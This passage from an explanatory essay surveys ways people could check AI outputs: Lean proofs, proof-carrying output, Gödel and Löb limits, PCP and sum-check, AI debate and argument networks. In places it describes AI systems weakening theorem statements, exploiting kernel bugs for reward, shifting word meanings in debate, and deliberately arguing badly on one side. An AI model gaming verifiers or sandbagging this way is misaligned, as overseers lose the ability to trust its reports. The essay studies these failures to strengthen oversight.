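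Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and Hansen also proved that no computer program can always resolve the ambiguities correctly when translating it into Lean. In a precise sense, this is harder than the halting problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. His theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out people getting a particular statement right. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement about the zeta function leaves little room for a trick, because it is nine lines long and relies on a definition already in Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone who knows the subject can check nine lines, but a statement that depends on dozens of new definitions takes more work to check because each definition can hide a mistake.

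The danger grows when one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since it can make its job easier by weakening the statement. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous blogger gasstationmanager (2026) notes that many researchers who now formalise their work with AI are relatively new to Lean, and that some may not know the pitfalls of trusting a proof because it compiled. The blogger recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check that the proofs establish exactly those statements. People then have to read only that directory.

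### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

An axiom is a premise that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, but an author can add others. An author can also leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, in which case Lean treats the missing step as an axiom and prints a warning. A single axiom that introduces a contradiction makes every statement provable. For example, an author who adds `axiom cheat : False` can prove that 2 + 2 = 5 in one more line. A reader can easily check for such axioms with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and can refuse any that she does not recognise.

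A bug in the kernel is harder to notice. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers had found about one bug a year in Coq that could let someone prove a falsehood. Human authors hardly ever run into these bugs by accident. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to exploit them and can try far more strange inputs than a person can, so the earlier worry about writing many drafts also applies here, though less strongly. The usual defence is to check the proof with several independently written kernels, because a false proof would then need a bug in each of them. According to Lean's developers, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for independent proof checkers, opened in 2026.

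None of this shows whether premises about the world are true. The kernel accepts `h1` only because the author listed it as a premise, and for the same reason it would accept a premise about what an AI system will do once people switch it on.

### Programs and answers that carry their own proofs

Outside pure mathematics, a user often wants assurance about software or a single decision. In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to provide it for software. Suppose a company wants to run a stranger's program but fears that it will read memory belonging to someone else. The company first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only a certain block of memory. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The company's computer works out from the program's instructions what must be true for the program to obey the policy, then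 checks that the proof establishes this.

The company doesn't need to know who the stranger is. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the company rejects the package, or the proof still fits and the altered program is also safe. The stranger has the hard job of finding the proof, and the company only has to check it. The program can then run at full speed, because the computer doesn't need to monitor each memory access. But the company learns only that the program obeys the policy, so a program that reads only permitted memory but computes the wrong salaries would pass.

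*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to the answers of AI systems. In proof-carrying output, an authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. An AI system's answer *y* to a signed input *x* complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The system supplies a proof of compliance along with *y*, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. She can keep these private until an audit but can't change them once the commitment is recorded.

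Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. They exclude free prose from the scheme, which also does not check whether the inputs are authentic or whether the rule is the right one. A taxpayer who leaves out half of her income can therefore receive a valid proof that she owes very little. The rule φ also has to be simple enough that a computer could in principle evaluate it without a proof. For many tax returns an ordinary calculation would do just as well, and the proposal's record of who checked what, and when, may be more useful than the proof. An AI system's design for a particle accelerator is much harder to cover, because nobody has a rule φ that separates safe designs from dangerous ones.

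### Can a system of rules vouch for itself?

So far we have assumed that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that there is a limit to what a formal proof of consistency can do. He found a way to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. A system of rules S that includes basic arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs, including the claim that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent, and a program can check its proofs, then S can't prove its own consistency.

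The reasoning starts from a sentence G that amounts to "S has no proof of G". Suppose S did prove G. A program could check that proof, so S could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore has no proof of G. This argument is simple enough to carry out within S itself, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". A consistent S therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G by *modus ponens*.

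Martin Löb extended the result in 1955. He showed that, even for a single statement P, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only if it already proves P. To see why, suppose S proves this, and add to S the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that S has no proof of P. But adding "P is false" to S causes a contradiction only if S proves P, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, which means that S proves P.

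The kernel can check a particular proof without establishing that its rules are consistent, so these theorems do not weaken that check. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. Mathematicians therefore rely on other evidence of consistency, such as a century of use without a contradiction or a proof in another system. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's rules are consistent if a certain strengthened version of standard set theory is. The question is then whether that version is consistent, and many more people have studied set theory than Lean's rules.

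The limits matter more if an AI system proposes rules that its users don't yet trust. Many new rules only save time. If the system can supply a program that expands every use of the new rule into steps of S, the kernel can check the expansion, and people take no additional risk. Other rules allow proofs of new theorems but come with a guarantee that they are consistent if S is. For example, Gödel proved that adding the once-controversial axiom of choice to the other standard axioms of set theory can't create a contradiction unless one was there already.

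The trusted system S can't prove that adding a new rule keeps it consistent if the rule is strong enough to prove that S is consistent. Since S is part of the enlarged system, S would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent system. S can't even prove that the enlarged system is consistent if S is, because the enlarged system could combine that result with its proof that S is consistent and so prove its own consistency. A cleverer AI system can't get around this, since the proof that people want does not exist in the rules they trust (unless those rules are inconsistent). Even a proof of consistency would not show that a new rule is true. If S is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem adding the axiom "S is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, although the axiom is false.

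In 2013, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related problem for an AI system that designs its own successor. If the system acts only on what it can prove in S, it needs a proof that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of this when the successor also uses S. The system can approve a successor with weaker rules, but each later successor would need even weaker rules.

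Most present-day mathematics needs only rules that people already accept, so an AI system could prove a great deal before anyone had to consider stronger ones. If the system did ask for stronger rules, its users could look for contradictions and test whether the rules gave correct answers in cases they could check. They could not prove that they should accept the rules, and the system's case for them would be an ordinary argument, which users would have to judge without a kernel.

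## Can a few checks vouch for a long argument?

A proof assistant's kernel checks every line of a proof, which takes very little computing time. Checking every line becomes impractical when each step needs a person's judgement, or when the argument is too long even for a computer to check. An auditor with too many invoices takes a random sample, and someone checking a long argument could try the same. Suppose the argument has 10,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and she checks 100 at random. She has a 1 per cent chance of finding the wrong step, and would have to check 9,900 steps to raise that chance to 99 per cent.

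Sampling works better when mistakes are common. If 100 of the 10,000 steps were wrong, the same sample would contain at least one nearly two-thirds of the time. But a dishonest prover needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion, and a prover who expects a random sample has no reason to make more. Computer scientists have found two ways around this. They can require the prover to write the argument in a form where any mistake spreads almost everywhere, or they can bring in a second prover who points to the mistake.

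### Rewriting a proof so that mistakes spread

The first approach relies on a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power, here 2. The examples below use arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 50 + 60 = 13. This leaves only the numbers from 0 to 96. Because 97 is prime, two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* of them. For example, two different straight lines meet at most once.

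A list of ten numbers can be replaced by a longer table. Exactly one polynomial of degree 9 or less has the ten numbers as its values at *x* = 0, 1, …, 9, and the table lists its values at all 97 points. Changing one of the ten numbers gives a different polynomial, which agrees with the old one at no more than nine points, so at least 88 of the 97 entries change. A person who compares the old and new lists at one random position notices the change 10 per cent of the time. If she compares the two tables instead, she notices it at least 90 per cent of the time.

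The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several other computer scientists proved in the 1990s, extends this idea to proofs. The prover takes an ordinary formal proof, turns the rules for its steps into equations between numbers, and writes a longer table that encodes those numbers. The checker reads a few random positions in the table and tests whether the entries are consistent with each other. Her tests must also catch a prover who fills the table with something other than a proper encoding.

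If the claim is true and the prover is honest, every test succeeds. If the claim is false, each test fails at least half the time, whatever the prover writes in the table. Twenty independent rounds therefore let a false claim through less than once in a million times. The number of entries the checker reads in each round stays the same whether the original proof had a thousand lines or a billion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a version in which she reads just three bits, although one such reading separates true claims from false ones only imperfectly. The prover has to finish the table before she picks the positions, since otherwise it could write entries in those positions that would pass the test.

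### Why the claim has to be formal

The equations in the table come from the code of a program that checks whether an ordinary proof is correct. If a claim has no such program, the prover has nothing to encode.

Suppose an argument depends on 10,000 answers from human experts, such as whether each clause of a contract is fair. No equation connects the answer about one clause to the answer about the next, so a prover who lies about a single clause can encode the false list correctly, and the table will pass every test of the encoding. The checker can catch the lie only by asking an expert about that clause, and if she asks about 100 clauses at random, her chance of picking it is back to 1 per cent.

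Computer scientists study computations that can consult a black box, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as such a box and point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that use one.

### Checking a sum by asking questions

A checker can verify some claims more easily if she can question the prover instead of only reading what it wrote. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which verifies an enormous sum this way. It also works on a small sum, such as the values of

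*g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + 1 (modulo 97)

when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that the four values add up to 9. The checker could easily confirm this herself (1 + 1 + 3 + 4), but suppose she can afford to calculate *g* only once.

1. The prover adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 5*x* + 2. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
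2. She draws a random number from 0 to 96 for *x* and gets 10. At this point 5*x* + 2 equals 52, so the prover must now show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends 10*y* + 21. She tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, gets 21 and 31, and confirms that they add up to 52.
4. She draws *y* = 5, and the prover's expression gives 71. She then calculates *g*(10, 5) = 50 + 20 + 1 = 71 herself. Both sides agree, so she accepts.

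Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 5*x* + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, and the first check would fail. It could send 6*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 8. When she draws *x* = 10, this expression equals 62, but the true value is 52, so the prover has to defend another false sum. It might send 20*y* + 21, which gives 21 and 41 and passes the next check. She draws *y* = 5 and gets 121, or 24 modulo 97. But she calculates *g*(10, 5) herself and gets 71, so she rejects the claim.

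The prover can escape detection only if one of her random draws hits a point where its false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/97 in the first round and, if that fails, at most 1/97 in the second. A false sum therefore survives with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 per cent. This limit depends only on her random draws, so the prover's skill doesn't affect it.

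But she must keep each draw secret until the prover has committed to an expression. If the prover had known that she would draw *x* = 10, it could have sent 56*x* + 74. Modulo 97, this expression gives 74 and 33 in the first check, which add up to the false total of 10, and it gives the true value of 52 at *x* = 10. The prover could then have answered honestly for the rest of the protocol.

If the polynomial *g* has *n* variables, with degree at most *d* in each, and the arithmetic uses a prime modulus *q*, the checker accepts a false sum with probability at most *nd*/*q*. This is the tighter form of the limit in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), whose main aim was a machine-checked proof of such a limit. With 100 variables, the sum has 2<sup>100</sup> terms, about 10<sup>30</sup>, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of *g*. If no variable has a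 power higher than 1 and the modulus is slightly above 2<sup>100</sup>, the probability of accepting a false sum is less than 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>.

### What questioning a prover adds

A sum can also express a claim in logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The last expression adds up to 3 over the four combinations of *a* and *b*, because three of them make "*a* or *b*" true. To show that no combination of 100 facts would make a complicated formula true, a prover can show that the corresponding sum is 0. The modulus has to be larger than the number of combinations. Nobody knows how to write a short ordinary proof for every claim of this kind.

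Adi Shamir took this further by proving that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP (for "interactive proof") is the class of problems that an untrusted prover can settle by answering a checker's questions. The checker may use randomness but must work in polynomial time, meaning that her work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, which may take exponential time and so quickly become impractical as the board grows. Shamir's theorem implies that a checker can verify the result of a calculation that would take her too long to do herself, even if she can't trust the prover who did it.

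The theorem lets the prover use unlimited computation. It also has the same weakness as the PCP theorem, because the checker's tests rely on polynomials that come from a formal description of the problem, and she has no such description if the problem includes 10,000 human judgements.

### Two provers and one path through the argument

Debate handles human judgements by adding an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems compete. Each answers a question, and they then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins.

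Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would be a large tree, with a branch for each consideration, such as beaches, prices and weather, and further branches for the replies. The debate follows a single path through this tree. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bob's objection to Alaska was good.

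With a question about prime numbers, each step is exact. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob asks her to divide the total between the two halves of the range. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob picks the second half, and she divides those three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks the range from 13 to 16. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge works out that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

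The judge sees all the earlier statements and confirms that Alice's subtotals add up, but the result depends on the last small claim. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion takes about 40 rounds. A few numbers picked at random from the trillion would almost never include the one Alice lied about, but Bob knows where it is and leads the judge to it.

Irving and colleagues show how far this extends by replacing the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. When Alice makes one statement *x* about a question *q*, she wins if *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. Debates with one statement cover the class NP, the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, Alice can be sure of winning only if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*. Each further turn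 adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE.

Under Shamir's theorem, a single prover can settle the same questions without a second debater. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate theorem still holds when everyone involved can consult a black box, while Shamir's theorem does not. In a debate, Bob can expose a lie about whether a clause is fair by pointing to the clause for the judge to read, without needing an equation.

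### Questioning copies of a debater

An opponent can't always find a small false claim, because a debater may change what the words mean. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this happened in 2019, when people debated physics problems. In one problem, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air, displacing more water would make the tub spill over, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The step looks like *modus ponens*, and a checker who only compares words would accept it.

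Their remedy is cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, asking, for example, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know what was said later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the second part of the argument. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first part. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. The researchers could only approximate this with people, for example by sending a debater's partner out of the room. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that with a language model, one can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

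Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long. Suppose Alice claims that someone could tile a floor 2<sup>100</sup> squares wide with a certain set of patterned tiles so that all neighbouring edges match. Nobody could write out the whole pattern, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice which tile goes on a particular square, and another copy which tile goes next to it. If no valid pattern exists, any fixed set of answers contains a mismatch, and the judge needs to see only the two mismatched tiles. Without cross-examination, Alice could invent each tile to fit the ones she had already mentioned.

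### What the debate theorems assume

To find the mismatch, Bob may have to search more squares than any computer could. The original debate theorems avoid this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation, which Barnes and colleagues call clearly unrealistic. If the debaters have only ordinary computers, a liar can sometimes present an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Irving and colleagues described their results as analogies and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

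The theorems also hold only if the judge is reliable on small claims. Suppose a judge believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice can then claim that there are 26 primes up to 100 instead of 25, counting 91 as the extra one. Bob correctly narrows the dispute to 91 and still loses. Because Alice chooses where to lie, a single predictable mistake is enough, even if the judge is right about every other number. Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed this weakness in 2025. He wrote that the theoretical models assume that running the full, lengthy procedure with human answers would give a safe result, and that debate only lets people skip most of the steps. If people's answers contain systematic errors, the full procedure may be wrong too.

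Both debaters must also argue well. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AI models, at least one of them truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. In the experiments with human and AI judges, debate often, but not always, improved accuracy.

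### Debate between systems with limited computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate so that the honest side can win without unlimited computation. The simplest form of the protocol has three steps.

1. Alice carries out a procedure for answering the question and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the procedure calls for human judgement.
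2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge examines that step, consulting a person once if necessary. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

An honest Bob can carry out the same procedure and point to the first step where Alice's record differs from his. Everything before that step is correct, so the step itself must be wrong. An honest Alice only needs to avoid mistakes, because then Bob has nothing to point to. If the full procedure takes *T* steps, the honest side can win with at most about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against a liar with unlimited time. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, a person might need to read only the disputed one.

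People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that are partly random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study because its method has a clear flaw, and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

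Small errors in such predictions can add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem for random judgements needs an extra condition. If every probability in the procedure changes by no more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*². For a procedure of 10,000 steps, the guaranteed saving disappears once *K* reaches about 100. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the written protocol require millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the work grows with the length of the argument, and these constants shouldn't be used to estimate how many raters to hire. The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants, and advise trusting the Lean version if in doubt.

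### What the honest side must still do

The honest debater still has to carry out the whole procedure in steps that a person could check, and predict accurately what people would say about each one. Doubly-efficient debate therefore covers fewer problems than the original theorems. It saves people from reading a long argument, but only if they could have verified all of it given enough time.

An AI system may reach an answer by a much shorter route than the argument people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a system that has learned rules of thumb from its training data, while the version of its reasoning that people could check is about as long as the data itself. Suppose the system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes a million smaller steps. The honest debater would have to produce a billion steps to defend the answer.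 Expanding only the disputed step would take less work, but then the debaters may again face an argument whose flaw neither can find.

The procedure can include a search for a solution, as when Alice proposes a plan and justifies it step by step. In that case, the theorem guarantees that the debate will succeed only when the honest side already has a correct plan and justification. For the particle accelerator in Christiano's example, the system would need to supply a safety argument that engineers could verify completely, given enough time. Two debaters could then reduce the engineers' work to checking a small part of the argument, but they couldn't create such an argument if none existed.

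### When random spot checks are enough

Plain sampling works for some arguments that rely on human judgement, even with a single prover. Chen and colleagues study computations that are robust, meaning that the result holds even if a small fraction of the answers from the black box are wrong. Suppose a conclusion would survive errors in any 1 per cent of 10,000 human judgements. The checker then only has to make sure that no more than 1 per cent are wrong, rather than find a lone error. If more than 1 per cent are wrong, 500 random checks have a less than 1 per cent chance of finding no errors.

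The checker also has to know that the conclusion follows from the answers. In one protocol from Chen and colleagues, the prover first commits to the complete list of questions and answers with a short cryptographic code, so that it can't change them afterwards. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the committed answers lead to the conclusion. This part is ordinary computation and needs no human judgement. Finally, the checker opens random entries and asks people whether the answers are right. This protocol is safe only against provers with limited computation, because a prover with unlimited time could break the code. Chen and colleagues also give slower protocols without this weakness.

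They think many tasks could be made robust through repetition, for instance by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional slips, but not when most people share a mistaken belief. Many arguments also depend on every step, so they are not robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions of dollars because of misplaced commas in contracts and laws. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with showing that a checker with only one prover has no general shortcut when a computation's result can depend on every answer from a black box. As with the auditor's sample, a single lie can change the result without affecting any other answer.

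## What rules could govern arguments outside mathematics?

Debates and random spot checks let people skip most of a long argument, but someone still has to decide whether an individual step is right. The rules settle this in a formal proof, but when a step concerns the fairness of a contract or the safety of a machine, people usually rely on judgement and often disagree.

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to extend calculation to questions outside mathematics. Two people who disagreed about morals or metaphysics would say "let us calculate" and find the mistake. He thought lesser minds could then at least follow the greatest ones, which is close to what people now want from checking a superhuman AI system. He never carried out the plan and wondered whether humanity was mature enough for it.

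### What the rules would have to fix

Rules for arguments in plain English would have to fix what each word means, because even *modus ponens* fails when a word changes meaning between two premises, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. For example, an AI system arguing that an accelerator's control room is safe could define "safe" as a radiation dose below 1 millisievert a year. This definition prevents the shift in meaning, but it leaves out fires and electric shocks.

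The rules would also have to limit how much reasoning a single step can contain. "The shielding is a metre thick, so the control room is safe" may well be true, but it leaves out a calculation, and a reviewer who accepts it is trusting the author to have done that calculation correctly.

Uncertainty is a further problem, because most premises about the world are only probable. If the pump works 90 per cent of the time, and the magnets stay cold 90 per cent of the time when it does, these two facts guarantee only that the magnets stay cold at least 81 per cent of the time. With a chain of seven such claims, the guaranteed probability of the conclusion falls below 50 per cent. Without a rule for combining the probabilities, a prover could claim 90 per cent confidence in the conclusion of a chain of any length.

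Finally, the rules need to specify which premises, such as instrument readings or published measurements, a prover can use without further support. Otherwise the prover can assume the disputed point.

Some people doubt that much real disagreement fits this form. Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended ignoring arguments one can't assess, always turns down the many grant applications he gets for projects to improve debate. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he writes that he has seen a dozen such projects fail, and that debates almost never consist of arguments anyone could map as premises and conclusions. Jamie Joyce, who works on such maps, replied in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. Joyce's goal is to record everything people have claimed about a contested issue, with the evidence, rather than to get two strangers to agree. Readers then wouldn't each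 need four years of research to make sense of the issue.

Alexander and Joyce discuss arguments between people, who rarely begin by listing their premises. Developers could require an AI system to do so, although the premises it lists might not be its real reasons.

### Argument networks

Tor Økland Barstad has proposed a three-stage method for computers to enforce rules like these. He had in mind future systems with superhuman abilities that may not be truthful. The method is partly a backup plan in case such systems arrive before anyone knows how to align them.

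1. An AI system breaks its argument into a network of small pieces, called nodes. Each node contains either an assumption or one step of reasoning, with its premises and conclusion. The system defines ambiguous terms and marks which conclusions serve as premises elsewhere.
2. Other models predict how particular human reviewers would judge each node. They predict whether a reviewer would agree, how confident she would be, and how she would answer standard questions, such as whether the step relies on an assumption that it doesn't list.
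3. A program called a scoring function combines these predictions with other facts about the network into a score. A high score is supposed to mean that people can trust the conclusion.

A reviewer judges each node separately and preferably doesn't know what the whole network is about. If she rejects the final conclusion but thinks it follows from the premises in front of her, she should accept the step. This gives the system less opportunity to persuade her with a good story.

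Barstad expects that reviewing even a small step could take 30 to 60 minutes, because the reviewer has to learn the terms and check that she has understood them. People would therefore review only a few nodes, or none, and the models would predict how people would review the rest. Developers can test the predictions by showing some nodes to real reviewers, but those reviewers would be reading text from a system that might manipulate them. Barstad would start with nodes based on arguments by people, and keep the reviewers away from the internet and from anyone operating the system.

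Reviewers could also approve an inference rule once and let a program apply it as often as needed. Parts of a network could then be formal proofs, and people would use their judgement to connect those proofs to claims about the world.

The scoring function can be very strict. Barstad suggests allowing only a short list of templates and giving a score of zero to any network with a step that doesn't fit one of them. One simple template is "X is an A; everything that is an A is also a B; therefore X is a B", and the argument's author may fill in only the names.

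The function could also give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. The models would identify them by predicting how easily each person would accept contradictory claims. If 1 per cent of these reviewers would reject a step, compared with the usual rate of less than 0.1 per cent, that could count as a warning even if everyone else would accept the step.

The program could score a whole network by assigning each node a probability of being wrong, taking into account that similar nodes tend to be wrong together. It would then simulate many random sets of wrong nodes and count how often the remaining nodes still connected the assumptions to the conclusion.

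### Testing the rules for wiggle room

Barstad's main test of a scoring function is to ask an AI system for the highest-scoring network it can build supporting a claim, and then for the highest-scoring one opposing it. If both score highly, the rules have what he calls wiggle room, and a high score is poor evidence that a claim is true.

For example, suppose a scoring function accepts a network if each step fits a template and at least 95 per cent of reviewers would agree with that step. An AI system has to argue that a single radiation dose of 5,000 millisieverts is harmless. It starts from the premise that a dose of zero is harmless, and its first step is "if a dose of 0 millisieverts is harmless, so is a dose of 1". The next step goes from 1 to 2, and so on. Few reviewers would object to any of these steps, since such a small increase seems to make no difference. After 5,000 steps, the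 system reaches its conclusion, although a dose that large kills about half the people who receive it if they are not treated.

Next, the system has to argue that 1 millisievert is dangerous. It starts from the premise that 5,000 millisieverts is dangerous and works down one millisievert at a time. Reviewers accept these steps as readily as the others. But the first network implied that 1 millisievert is harmless, so the rules support contradictory conclusions. The people running the test can see this without knowing anything about radiation.

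The rules could require measurable definitions, such as "harmless means a risk of death below 1 per cent". A reviewer would then need to know the risk at each dose, and the step that crosses the threshold would fail. Alternatively, the scoring function could multiply together the reviewers' confidence in each step. If they are 99.9 per cent confident of each one, their confidence in a chain of 5,000 steps is only 0.7 per cent, so both networks would get a low score.

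But a correct argument with 5,000 steps would get the same low score. Barstad uses "reach" for the range of questions that high-scoring networks can settle, and he accepts that reducing wiggle room may also reduce reach. He can imagine a scoring function that works well in mathematics and computer science but not elsewhere.

AI systems could also help design the scoring function and be rewarded for low wiggle room and wide reach. But a system could eliminate wiggle room dishonestly, by writing a function that gives high scores only to conclusions it favors. Barstad would restrict what the systems can write. The code would have to be short, and any questions to reviewers would have to come from a fixed list or be approved as general. The function couldn't, for instance, deduct points whenever reviewers would say that a node reaches a particular conclusion.

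He would then test the restrictions the same way. They are too loose if one permitted scoring function supports a claim and another supports its opposite, even if neither function alone can support both.

### Is consistency enough?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out to Barstad that rules can be consistent without leading to the truth. A scoring function might support only one side of every question and still support the wrong one. Wentworth also asked why restrictions written by people would help if those people didn't understand what they were doing.

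Barstad agrees that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks a deceptive scoring function would be harder to write than an honest one, because it would have to give correct results wherever people could check them and wrong results on a few chosen questions, within a tight limit on code. He compares it to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than a watertight bowl. He would also have AI systems look for high-scoring networks whose conclusions people could easily prove wrong, such as false predictions about what a program will output.

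This is a reasonable defense against deliberate, narrowly targeted deception, but it is weaker against mistakes that most people share. A scoring function that accepts whatever careful reviewers accept can be short and consistent, but it will be wrong wherever they are consistently wrong. Tests that take little effort would reveal such mistakes only on questions that people can already check.

Wentworth also worried that reviewers might lack the expertise to judge a step, or even to realise they lacked it. Barstad concedes that some arguments may not break down into pieces that people can understand. But he thinks there are usually many ways to support a conclusion, so the system can look for one that uses only steps people can judge. To establish Pythagoras' theorem, for example, it could write a theorem-proving program and argue that the program is reliable, without explaining any proof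 of the theorem. He thinks the method might be enough even if it worked for only a small fraction of arguments.

Another critic objected to treating contradiction as failure, since people often consider good arguments for and against a claim, treating both as provisional, while they make up their minds. Barstad replied that a network can reach an uncertain conclusion as long as each step towards it is firm. It might show that certain evidence makes a claim more likely under a stated rule for updating beliefs. When the critic questioned whether human judgement of arguments should be the standard of truth, Barstad answered that the alternatives depend on it too, because someone who runs an experiment or a program still needs an argument for what the result means.

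The test for wiggle room also works only if the AI system does its best on both sides. To get people to believe a claim, a system could argue well for it and deliberately argue badly against it, which would make the rules look tight even if they weren't. Barstad leaves the problem of preventing this "as an exercise to the reader". His proposal is not backed by experiments, and he recommends exploring it alongside other approaches.

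### Workers who see only one piece

Barstad assumes, among other things, that people can judge a piece of an argument without seeing the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this assumption as part of its work on factored cognition.

In factored cognition, a worker with little time and little background knowledge receives a question. She can answer it herself or split it into smaller questions for other workers, who see only the piece they receive and can split it again. She then combines their answers. If groups could answer hard questions this way, developers could train AI systems on the small tasks, where people can still tell good work from bad.

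In 2020, Ought reported an experiment with short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants identified some of the bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought described the method as brittle even for arguments with a few steps. Ought expected clearer guidelines and more varied kinds of evidence to improve the results.

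Later experiments gave the pieces to language models. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until only one remained. A person checking a later summary could compare it with the summaries it was based on, without reading the book. People who had read the books rated the final summaries out of 7. Roughly 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for summaries written by people, and about 15 per cent scored 5. Many of its summaries read like lists of events, perhaps because the model never processed the whole book at once.

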